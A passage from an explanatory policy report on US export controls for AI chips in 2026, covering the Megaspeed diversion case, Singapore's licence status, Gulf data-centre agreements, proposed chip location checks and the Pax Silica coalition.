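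The evidence for remote use differs because much of that business was done openly. Parekh (2026), in the investment newsletter *AI*, summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation of giant data centres in Malaysia, from Johor to Senawang, that have become a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies. Parekh argues that the US government mostly chose this system, and for good reasons. BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 support the claim that it was a choice. It is less clear that the choice was a good one, since those opinions came long before anyone trained a large language model.

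BIS now takes a stricter view of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of those data centres. Operators that relied on the old opinions therefore have to worry about past contracts as well as future ones.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed rents out computing power from its data centres and was a large Nvidia customer, with reported deals of about $12 billion. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 for possible export control violations. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, and in November 2026 US authorities confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026).

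On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed an indictment containing their most direct allegation so far, that Megaspeed "purports to provide legitimate cloud computing services" but also helps to divert Nvidia technology to China (Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026)). They accuse a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, of financing servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinating the servers' shipment to China. They also say that Shao's electronics company has ties to Megaspeed and the Chinese military.

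The indictment adds Shao to a case that began in March against people connected with Super Micro, a Californian server manufacturer. Prosecutors allege that the scheme diverted servers worth more than $2.5 billion. At $400,000 each, that would be about 6,250 servers with 50,000 chips in total, roughly as many as the Diffusion Rule would have licensed for a middle-tier country over three years. The $2.5 billion covers the entire alleged scheme, and Megaspeed's part may be smaller.

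No court has found that Megaspeed diverted chips, and prosecutors have not charged the company. It says it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" and has systems for complying with US export controls. Of the four men charged, one pleaded guilty in October, one has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial, and two, including Shao, are fugitives, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Super Micro, which also faces no charges, blames "three rogue individuals" and says it cut off Megaspeed in February 2025. Huang told Congress in early December that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed, and promised to find out what had happened. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang had broken the law.

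If the allegations are true, they support the licence requirement for Singapore more than the control on remote access, because they concern servers that physically went to China. Exporters did not need a destination-based licence for Singapore at the time. If they had, officials could have examined the buyer before the servers left, when the Commerce Department was already investigating Megaspeed. However, a licence requirement would not fully solve the problem, because officials largely depend on what the applicant tells them.

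### Singapore as partner and diversion risk

Singapore's position is the most contradictory of the five. Already in the favoured Country Group A:6 and a participant in the launch of Pax Silica, it signed the coalition's San Francisco Declaration days before the November rule took effect. Its treatment now depends on the goods, the location and the owner:

| Transaction | Treatment since 19 November 2026 |
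|---|---|
| Certain quantum equipment for Singapore | Licence needed, with a presumption of approval because of A:6 |
| H100s for a Singaporean-owned data centre in Singapore | Licence needed for the destination |
| H100s for an American-owned data centre in Singapore | No licence for the destination if the reporting conditions are met |
| H100s for a Singaporean-owned data centre in Japan | No licence for the destination |
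| H100s for any of these data centres, if it will rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Licence needed for the end use |

The fourth row is odd if the concern is companies like Megaspeed. The five-country requirement depends on the place of delivery, so a suspect company from Singapore faces less scrutiny for a delivery to Osaka than for one to Singapore. BIS can still act against such a company by name, or use the end-use control if the company rents to Chinese customers.

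The two classifications are easier to reconcile if they measure different things. Pax Silica brings together countries that can contribute to the supply chain, and Singapore has chip factories, engineers and a large port. But goods from all over the world pass through that port, which is a reason to worry about diversion.

In July 2026, Singapore's authorities brought further fraud and money laundering charges against four people, and new charges against four companies, over servers that may have contained controlled Nvidia chips (Hsiao (2026), in *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case*). Because the United States imposed its chip controls alone, a foreign prosecutor may have to show that someone lied to a supplier or hid the proceeds, not just that the chips went to China.

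These prosecutions did not keep Singapore off the list. BIS could reply that it judges risk rather than effort, and that cases this large are evidence of risk. But if a government gets the same treatment whether or not it prosecutes, the list gives it little reason to try harder. The threat of a further downgrade gives it some incentive, but a clear route off the list would be a better one.

The Singaporean government responded cautiously, saying it was reviewing the controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Singapore and Malaysia have since stepped up their investigations of Nvidia chips, and Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for all its restricted processors (Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*). BIS would want this response from a listed country, but the publicity around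 Megaspeed might have produced it without the rule.

### Shipment halts and objections

The first commercial effects went well beyond what the rule requires. On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Super Micro told buyers that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). The report relied on three unnamed people. The halt did not include Brazil, and it was unclear whether it was a pause to work out the new requirements or something longer.

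BIS is letting qualifying shipments that were already on their way on 19 November arrive without a new licence until 21 December. This does not cover servers that were still in a warehouse on 19 November, even if the buyer had paid for them months earlier.

Nvidia's sellers have also told smaller cloud companies that they will not supply any company that provides capacity to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report described in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The rule allows up to 12 million TPP without a licence, exempts recommender systems, and lets operators apply for more. The sellers' position removes all three options. This position makes sense for sellers, who earn little from checking a customer's tenants and could be in serious trouble if the customer lies. Nvidia has particular reason to be careful, because it has delayed its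 quarterly report while it examines possible export control violations.

The financial effects are already large. Nanos and colleagues write that some operators who had signed up Chinese customers are reportedly looking for buyers for their Nvidia hardware, and that banks have paused lending to such projects. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or operators have delayed or cancelled since the rule. The total does not separate delays from cancellations, and some of these projects may resume once BIS has granted the first licences.

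For a Malaysian university or bank that wants its own servers, Nvidia's reported halt is worse than the licence requirement. The buyer could convince BIS that it has no Chinese tenants, but it can't apply to the US government to overturn a supplier's commercial decision. The halt also reportedly made no exception for American-owned data centres in Malaysia, which are legally exempt from the destination requirement. A country's formal classification therefore sets only the minimum level of caution, and suppliers can be stricter.

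Companies can send BIS comments until 19 January 2027, and BIS has yet to respond formally. Morrison Foerster expects the 12 million threshold and how linked sites are added up to be key issues. Operators can argue that 758 H100s is a small installation by 2026 standards and that they would have to investigate the ownership of many ordinary customers. BIS says data centres, foundries and exporters must all carry out "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership. It presents the rule as compatible with selling American technology widely for legitimate purposes.

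SemiAnalysis thinks that Chinese AI laboratories may also adapt by moving training to China and using foreign data centres mainly to run finished models. That would fit the rule's limits, since running a model is easier to spread over small, separate sites than training one. It would also increase demand in China for domestic and smuggled chips, which would put more pressure on the border checks that BIS considers weak in the five countries.

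## Access granted to a company or data centre instead of a country

A government can also approve a particular buyer, with conditions. A careful company in a country the government doesn't fully trust can then get chips without waiting for the country's classification to improve. The United States has tried this through a formal programme for data centres and agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Congress is also considering a bill that would require checks on the chips' location.

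### The programme for validated data centres

The validated end user programme began with companies in China and India. BIS extended it to data centres in October 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). A data centre could apply from any country where AI chips needed a licence, except the embargoed D:5 countries. The eligible countries then included the Gulf states.

The process has five steps:

1. **Application.** The company lists its current and potential customers and any dealings with blacklisted organisations. It also submits plans for guarding the building, protecting the network and controlling what staff can reach, and says how much computing power each use will need.
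2. **Government assurances.** The company's government has to contact the Commerce and State Departments and give assurances that the technology will be used safely.
3. **Vote.** A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decides. According to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, approval must be unanimous.
4. **Conditions.** BIS sends an approval letter with terms for that site. They can include visits by US inspectors, a ban on access for people working for blacklisted organisations, and a ceiling on the computing power that the company provides to customers of concern.
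5. **Reports.** Twice a year the data centre reports its stock of chips, how it uses them and who its customers are.

An approved company can move chips only between its own approved sites. It also needs separate permission to send them abroad.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened the programme, it expected only ten applications and planned to list each approved data centre by name and location in the regulations. It is unclear whether any data centre has completed the process. Companies had little time to apply before the terms became uncertain, because the AI Diffusion Rule changed them after only three months and BIS then declined to enforce that rule. The Emirati companies that might have been obvious candidates later got access through a separate list.

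The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also revoke validated status. In September 2025 it removed Intel, Samsung and SK hynix operations in China from the older list (*Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*, 2025). A data centre that depends on the status takes the same risk, which matters because its owner may need new chips every few years.

### How many chips the Gulf can buy

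The United Arab Emirates and the United States agreed on a framework for technology cooperation in May 2025. It includes a 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster. In return, the Emirates promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, is building the first data centre, called Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it.

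Saudi Arabia signed its own AI partnership with the United States in November 2025. The main Saudi buyer is Humain, owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. During the same visit, the crown prince raised a general pledge to invest in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion, but he did not promise to match each Saudi data centre with an American one.

Official figures for deliveries are incomplete. The clearest come from Microsoft, which said in November 2025 how much computing power it had already installed in the Emirates. It measured this in A100s, an Nvidia chip two generations older than the GB300.

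| Date | Buyer | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| By November 2025 | Microsoft, in the Emirates | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s, installed |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, in the Emirates | Licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s |
| November 2025 | G42 | Authorisation for up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent |
| November 2025 | Humain | Authorisation for up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent |
| July 2026 | Emirati government, G42, Core42 and eight US companies | No limit in the rule |

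With a total processing performance (TPP) of 60,000 per GB300, each of the two authorisations of 35,000 chips comes to

**35,000 × 60,000 = 2.1 billion TPP**

That amount, approved for a single Gulf company, is about 2.7 times the three-year country cap of 790 million TPP in the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule. It also exceeds the 1.58 billion TPP that the rule would have let a validated company, one that had passed its security tests, have in one country at the end of 2025.

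The authorisation was small compared with the Emirati plans. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts including cooling, 35,000 chips would use 70 megawatts, or 7 percent of the first gigawatt. Using the full gigawatt would take half a million chips.

The Saudi plans are smaller so far. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the plan's 84 megawatts will go to an unnamed American customer. At 2 kilowatts per chip, the full 84 megawatts would power about 42,000 chips, 25,000 of them for that customer. A large part of the computing power in Saudi Arabia may therefore serve an American company, while Humain earns rent and gains experience running the site.

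### The Emirati list of approved buyers

BIS removed most of the remaining paperwork for selected buyers in July 2026. Under the rule that promoted the Emirates, AI chips need no licence if the recipient and every end user are on an approved list, as the Federal Register sets out. The list has three parts:

- **Emirati government agencies**, including the armed forces. State-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify.
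- **G42 and its cloud company Core42.** Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS issues a further notice.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries:** Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

BIS also intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. The list doesn't override the controls on end use, so G42 still needs a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company.

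To stay on the list after the expiry date, G42 and Core42 must either "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define the phrase. It could mean moving the headquarters, registering a new parent company in the United States, or selling a controlling stake to Americans. These would have very different effects on who controls the chips. Registration alone would give US courts more power over the company but could leave the same people in charge.

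This list is looser than the 2024 programme. The older programme approves specific data centres, whereas this list gives no addresses for G42 and Core42. The Secretary of Commerce decides on new applicants within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, so the Defense and Energy Departments have no vote. The rule also doesn't require approved companies to submit customer lists or chip inventories.

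G42 and Humain do have security obligations outside the rule. When the Commerce Department authorised their purchases in November 2025, it made the approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements. It did not publish the detailed terms, so outsiders can't judge whether they are as strict as those for a validated data centre. Morgan Lewis notes that some Emirati companies have developed systems for physical security, cybersecurity and preventing diversion to meet the conditions of earlier authorisations. It expects these systems to shape what the United States asks of other companies in the region.

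Those terms are important because American officials and lawmakers worried for years about G42's ties to Huawei and other Chinese companies. G42 said it removed Chinese equipment and sold its Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Defenders of the agreements see this as proof that access to American chips can lead a company to cut its Chinese ties, while critics doubt that outsiders can verify how fully G42 has cut them.

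Permission to buy also doesn't guarantee delivery. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) describes the region's plans as a huge bet on Nvidia, whose crisis in November threatened to complicate them. The approved list also lets a company buy from AMD, but a data centre designed around Nvidia's racks and software can't switch quickly.

### What the war with Iran showed

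The war that began on 28 February 2026 tested whether the Gulf is a safe place for so much computing power. Amazon reported in early March that drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The damage included broken power supplies and flooding from the fire-fighting systems, and customers had to move their work to other regions.

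Cloud companies usually protect customers by spreading a service over several buildings far enough apart that one fire or power cut won't stop them all. That protection is much weaker against an enemy who can attack several buildings on the same night. A 5-gigawatt cluster on one site would be an even more attractive target. Air defences reduce the danger, but they also have to protect airports, refineries and desalination plants.

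Companies are still active in the region. In October, Nvidia's Ruth Berry said that its Middle East plans "have not changed" (Combs, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*, 2026). On 8 December, G42's data-centre company Khazna announced that it had finished major construction work at two large developments (TradeArabia, *G42 completes major construction milestones at UAE-US AI Campus*, 2026). Nvidia and G42 both have commercial reasons to sound confident, but the construction work shows that investment is continuing.

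The war made the Emirates a more dangerous place, but it also improved the country's standing in Washington. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presents the July rule as a reward for the country's support. Military help is good evidence that a government is friendly, but it is a poor guide to whether a data centre there will survive the next war.

The physical risk to an American developer depends on what it uses the data centre for. If a strike on the data centre interrupts a service that answers users' questions, the developer can send the questions to another region with spare chips. A long training run is harder to move, although engineers regularly save copies of the unfinished model and can resume from the last one. Destroyed hardware might take months to replace while memory is scarce. A government whose computing power is all in its own country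 has fewer alternatives than a company with data centres on several continents.

### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump's July 2025 order created a programme for selling complete, or "full-stack", packages of American AI abroad. Each package has five layers: computing hardware and cloud services, data preparation tools, AI models, security measures, and applications for particular tasks such as teaching or medicine. A health ministry could in principle buy everything from servers to software for its doctors from one consortium.

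By July 2026 the Commerce Department had received 78 applications, three times its estimate, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials warned that Commerce and State lacked the staff for their growing work in commercial diplomacy.

In November the department chose 33 consortia led by 19 companies. The leaders include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, as IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) reports. US trade officials will present the packages to foreign governments and other customers. A second application route opened on 30 November for groups formed around a particular foreign deal. These groups have to supply only the layers the buyer wants, which should suit countries that already have data centres or want to run a local model on American hardware.

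The programme gives a status to sellers. A consortium gets government support and priority in export reviews (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*), but no contract. The government's help is also conditional, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen* (2026). The department did not name trusted buyer countries when it selected the consortia, and the 2025 order leaves export controls in force. A Malaysian ministry that buys a package may get a quicker answer from BIS, but it still needs the same licence and gains no right to buy the next generation of chips.

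Winter-Levy and Tawil argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) that the government should use the programme as economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. This is a sensible test, because Microsoft needs little help to sell cloud services in London, whereas a consortium might never offer a package in a poorer country without American loans or guarantees. The second route could help there, but it could also admit deals that companies have already negotiated on their own.

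### Checking where the chip is

A company's approval depends on it keeping its promises after delivery. The Chip Security Act, which is not yet law, would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have moved to a forbidden place. As of 8 December 2026, the House's annual defence bill included the Act, and Bloomberg reported that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days (AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026)).

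The version of the bill a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. The department could choose among several methods, including inspections, company statements and signals from the chips.

The signal method relies on the fact that nothing travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server measures the time for the round trip. Suppose a server in Singapore gets the answer from a chip in Johor, Malaysia, after 10 milliseconds. Light covers 300,000 kilometres a second, and the signal had to go both ways, so the chip can be at most

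**300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres away**

The chip cannot be in mainland China, which is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A smuggler can make the chip look farther away by delaying its response, but cannot make it look closer.

A slow answer proves much less than a fast one. If the answer takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 kilometres away, a range that includes both Johor and Shenzhen. Smuggling or a congested network could have caused the delay, and a chip that doesn't answer at all may be in China, in a warehouse or broken, so somebody still has to investigate. The check also fails if a smuggler can extract the chip's secret key and use it to answer from a computer in Johor.

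Even a perfect location check does not identify who is using a chip. It could help officials counter smuggling, but they would still need customer records to detect remote access. It also can't find restricted chips already in China unless Nvidia can add the function through a software update and the chips' owners install it.

Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether the method is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says engineers from Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about the conversation. The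 physics is simple, but protecting the key and running enough trusted servers near customers are harder.

The other methods have different weaknesses. A company's statement is only as reliable as the company. An inspector can count the chips in a building, but Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill's "periodic" inspections don't have to be surprise visits. An operator who knows the date could borrow chips for the day or hide evidence. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, and inspectors who enforce nuclear agreements make short-notice visits for the same reason.

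Foreign customers, such as government ministries, may object to chips that report their location to an American server, because they could worry that the chips also report other information or that the US government could switch them off. In 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in a chip made for their market, and Nvidia denied that its products had back doors or kill switches. A location check needs neither, but the United States would have to let customers verify this.

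### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | Cost | Flexibility | Risk of favouritism | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country list | Low for each sale | Slow to change | A whole country can gain or lose for political reasons | Depends on the country's own authorities |
| Validated data centre | High for both company and government | Conditions fit the site | Lower, with published criteria and a unanimous vote | Inspectors have an address and an inventory |
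| Emirati list | Low once a company is on it | New decisions within 30 days | High, with few published criteria | Few companies to watch, but no public reporting terms |
| Location check | Development costs, then little per chip | Same method in every country | Low | Finds chips that have moved, but not remote users |

One argument for the Gulf agreements is that the Gulf states have money and energy, and if the United States refused them, they could support Chinese suppliers, whose chips would come with no American conditions. The agreements also give American companies computing power in the Gulf at a time when power connections in the United States can take years. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argues that the July rule will strengthen AI security and has called some commentary on it inaccurate (Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).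 Core42 benefits directly from the rule, but his argument has some merit because a few large, well-funded operators are easier to supervise than hundreds of small ones.

Critics, including members of both parties in Congress, worry that chips or know-how could still reach China. They also object to placing strategic infrastructure in monarchies that could use it for surveillance or as leverage over American companies. The size of the sites adds to the concern about leverage. If OpenAI comes to depend on a gigawatt of data-centre capacity in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati government will gain influence over OpenAI and, indirectly, over the US government. The promised matching data centres in the United States reduce this danger if they open at about the same time.

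Favouritism is the most serious weakness of the Emirati model. Few countries can offer investments on the same scale, so a poorer government with equally good controls has less to bargain with. Personal interests can also raise suspicion. In 2025 MGX invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company partly owned by the Trump family. The White House denies any conflict of interest, and there is no public proof that the transaction affected the July rule. But the rule includes no explanation of why MGX deserves favourable treatment, which makes the suspicion harder to dismiss.

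Morgan Lewis expects the United States to use the Emirati rule as a template if it gives other Gulf or strategic partners comparable treatment. The 2024 programme contains much of what the rule lacks, including named sites, regular inventories and a Defense Department vote. BIS could add these requirements when it decides whether to renew G42's approval in April 2027. By then, the company may have far more chips to account for.

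## Pax Silica and what its members receive

Pax Silica is a coalition of governments that the US State Department launched on 12 December 2025. The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the mineral used to make silicon. The coalition's members want to build AI supply chains that depend less on China. Pax Silica is mostly about whom its members buy from and invest with, while export lists and company approvals determine who may receive American chips.

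Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, designed and leads Pax Silica. At an event held by CSIS, a Washington think tank, he called it "fundamentally an economic security coalition between the world's most technologically advanced economies".

### What the December 2025 Declaration commits members to

The founding text, the Pax Silica Declaration, has fewer than 600 words, and NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* prints it in full. The declaration covers almost everything that goes into AI, from minerals and energy to chips, networks and the models themselves. The signatories "encourage" joint projects in these areas, "seek" to build trusted networks and "intend" to cooperate on screening investments. The declaration does not oblige any government to spend money, change a law or approve an export. It sets no deadlines and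 creates no secretariat or procedure for settling disputes.

The Declaration comes closest to promising chips where it says that members "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. This would be little help to a government whose companies can't get a chip licence, because it commits members only to try and the Declaration doesn't define a trusted partner.

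Members also see a need to coordinate how they enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technology. The word "respective" means that each country keeps its own export controls.

Helberg told Reuters that the Declaration is "meant to be an operational document", according to IBTimes UK's *US‑Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China*, but its wording doesn't support that description. A non-binding agreement can still have practical effects. The Wassenaar Arrangement isn't a treaty either, but it has a detailed common list of goods, whereas the 2025 Declaration came without one.

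### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten governments went somewhat further on 15 November 2026, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. According to the State Department release reported in The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026), the declaration outlines a common framework for identifying the technologies and infrastructure that AI supply chains depend on. One aim is to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*).

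The definitions are too broad to help a customs officer decide which crates to open, as a narrow list could. 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times, says that "sensitive technologies" include software, materials and know-how, along with the parts, raw materials and equipment needed to make them. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, transport, communications, energy systems and digital platforms.

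The same report notes that the signers have not adopted a common control list or any binding limits on exports to China. Further steps depend partly on five proposed working groups. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists their subjects as innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply-chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience. If the members write a shared control list, the group on technology security and resilience is the most likely to start it.

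### Four kinds of participant

News reports often call every country that attends a Pax Silica meeting a member, which hides large differences.

| Status | Who has it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Signatory of the Declaration | 7 countries at launch, 25 signatories by August 2026 | Support for the coalition's general aims |
| Guest or observer | Taiwan, Canada, the EU and the OECD at launch | Taking part in a meeting without signing |
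| Signer of the AI Opportunity Statement | 35 countries, since June 2026 | Support for light regulation and wider access to AI |
| Signer of the San Francisco Declaration | 10 countries, since November 2026 | Cooperation on protecting technology and infrastructure |

The first seven signatories were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*. NE Global adds the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, while BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies* says that those two and Israel took part without signing. ITIF's list is probably right, because Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), the announcement of a talk by Helberg the month after the launch, names the same seven.

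The largest expansion came at a summit in Washington in June 2026. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) counts nine new parties, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counts ten new countries, perhaps because MLex includes the whole week. IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026) puts the total after the summit at 24, and ITIF counts 25 by August. The November signing in San Francisco did not change the total because its ten signers, the original seven plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, had all joined Pax Silica earlier.

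The EU moved from guest to signatory in June, when the European Commission signed on its behalf. According to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the Commission expects more secure chip supplies and new opportunities for European business. The EU's signature does not appear to replace those of its member states, since the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* lists Finland and the EU as separate members.

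Taiwan's status is less clear. It attended the launch as a guest, but Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* describes a grouping of 24 countries "plus the European Union and Taiwan". Taiwan is best described as now taking part in the coalition without counting as a signatory country, which is consistent with both accounts. The United States does not formally recognise Taiwan as a state, so American officials have a reason to keep it off a list of countries. Japan's foreign ministry avoided the problem by referring to 35 "countries and regions" at the June summit (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit* (2026)). The ambiguity has little effect on Taiwan's trade, because its tariff terms come from its own agreements with the United States.

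The AI Opportunity Statement is a separate document from the same summit. According to MLex's summary, its signers prefer pro-growth policies to strict AI regulation. They also agreed to cooperate on chip supply chains, expand access to computing power, make cross-border venture capital easier, and explore exporting packages of AI technology together (Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026)). The statement has 35 signers and the Declaration has 25, so at least ten governments have signed only the statement.

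### How a country gets in

The closest thing to an entry test in the Declaration is a reference to "reliable partners and suppliers committed to fair market practices". The Declaration doesn't explain how to measure reliability or fairness. A government that wants to join therefore has no checklist like the one data centres had under the 2024 programme for validated end users.

Most members bring something the others need, though that alone does not explain who joined and when. Japan makes silicon wafers, South Korea makes memory, and Singapore has chip factories and a large port. Australia has minerals, while Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have energy and money to invest. At the launch, BowerGroupAsia expected the coalition to add partners with strengths in minerals, technology or manufacturing.

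India was neither a signatory nor a participant in December 2025, and some there worried that it had missed a chance to work with like-minded governments. It signed a little over two months later, on the last day of an international AI summit it was hosting. Bhandari (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, had expected India to join eventually but not so soon. India's engineers and huge market were just as valuable in December, so diplomacy probably explains the timing better than any change in Indian industry.

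Canada was a guest at the launch, but critics were still complaining about its absence after the June summit. It has minerals, electricity and respected AI researchers, and it was in the top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule. It doesn't obviously fail any condition in the Declaration.

The Netherlands may be the most important country that did not sign at the launch, because ASML has a monopoly in EUV lithography. The Dutch government attended, and the Financial Times expected it to sign the San Francisco Declaration within days of the first ten signatories, along with Germany, Sweden and the Commission. The government has reason to be careful because it controls something that every other member needs, and broad promises about protecting technology could weaken its position in later arguments over where ASML may sell.

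### Projects and money so far

The most visible project is in the Philippines, which joined on 16 April 2026. The coalition's first infrastructure is to be a 16.2-square-kilometre zone at New Clark City, north of Manila, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. The plans include AI data centres. The Philippine government may regard the zone as a benefit of membership, but protesters gathered outside the US embassy in August, and tens of thousands demonstrated against the zone in November, as Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*.

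In March 2026, the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip infrastructure, and hoped to attract private investors and sovereign wealth funds. It still had to work with Congress on the allocation. Bureaucracy Times searched public records and could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had appropriated or the department had paid out.

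Even the full amount would be small for this industry. Divided equally among 25 signatories, it comes to

**$250 million ÷ 25 = $10 million each**

The fund is less than a thousandth of the $265 billion that TSMC plans to invest in Arizona. A sum this small is probably best spent on studies or guarantees that could persuade private lenders to finance a mineral refinery.

In June, Helberg cited the Pax Pass, a cargo scheme, and a project called Foundry School as practical results. The State Department has given more detail about another cargo project, the Silicon Highway, which is to begin in Panama. The system would compare cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, and use cryptography to verify shipments. Software would then estimate each shipment's risk so that customs officers could inspect the doubtful ones and let qualifying cargo through faster.

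This could help detect diversion if a smuggler describes the same servers differently at two ports. It would not catch a buyer who receives the servers legally and resells them a month later. An honest company that the system wrongly marks as suspicious could also lose its place in the fast lane, and Bureaucracy Times raises the question of how the company would get the error corrected.

The department opened applications for the Silicon Highway on 12 August and closed them eight days later. It described a commitment of up to $50 million, which would also have to cover any expansion beyond Panama, but the public listing showed estimated total funding of $0. As Bureaucracy Times notes, this discrepancy doesn't prove the money was missing. By 17 November, the publication had not been able to confirm any awards.

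In a statement on the 2027 budget, the Senate Appropriations Committee called for a State Department strategy that covers Pax Silica. This is committee guidance and may not become legally binding.

### Membership does not change chip licences

Pax Silica membership is not one of the criteria in the American chip rules. Singapore, for example, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026, and four days later the rules began requiring a licence to export AI chips there.

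Companies may still think the coalition matters for access. In February 2026 the Emirati technology group G42 announced an "assurance framework" for what Middle East AI News calls Pax Silica's compliance demands. The Declaration contains no specific demands on companies, so G42 may have been trying to show American officials that it could meet whatever standard they eventually chose.

The table compares ten countries on five lists as of December 2026. The licence column covers only destination-based requirements for a powerful chip such as the H100.

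| Country | Group A:5 | Tier in the 2025 scheme | Chip licence needed now | Pax Silica signatory | San Francisco signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes | Top | No | Yes | Yes |
| India | Yes | Middle | No | Yes | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, since July 2026 (previously D:4) | Middle | Yes, because the chip rule names it; approved buyers are exempt | Yes | Yes |
| Israel | No (A:6) | Middle | No | Yes | Yes |
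| Singapore | No (A:6) | Middle | Yes, with an exemption for US-owned buyers | Yes | Yes |
| Qatar | No | Middle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Philippines | No | Middle | No | Yes | No |
| Netherlands | Yes | Top | No | Not at launch; the EU signed in June 2026 | Not among the first ten |
| Canada | Yes | Top | No | No | No |
| Taiwan | No (A:6) | Top | No | Takes part, but not counted as a signatory country | No |

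Canadian companies get the best possible treatment under the export lists, although their government is outside the coalition. Qatar has signed both declarations, but a Qatari company still needs a licence for a single H100 because the country is in Group D:4.

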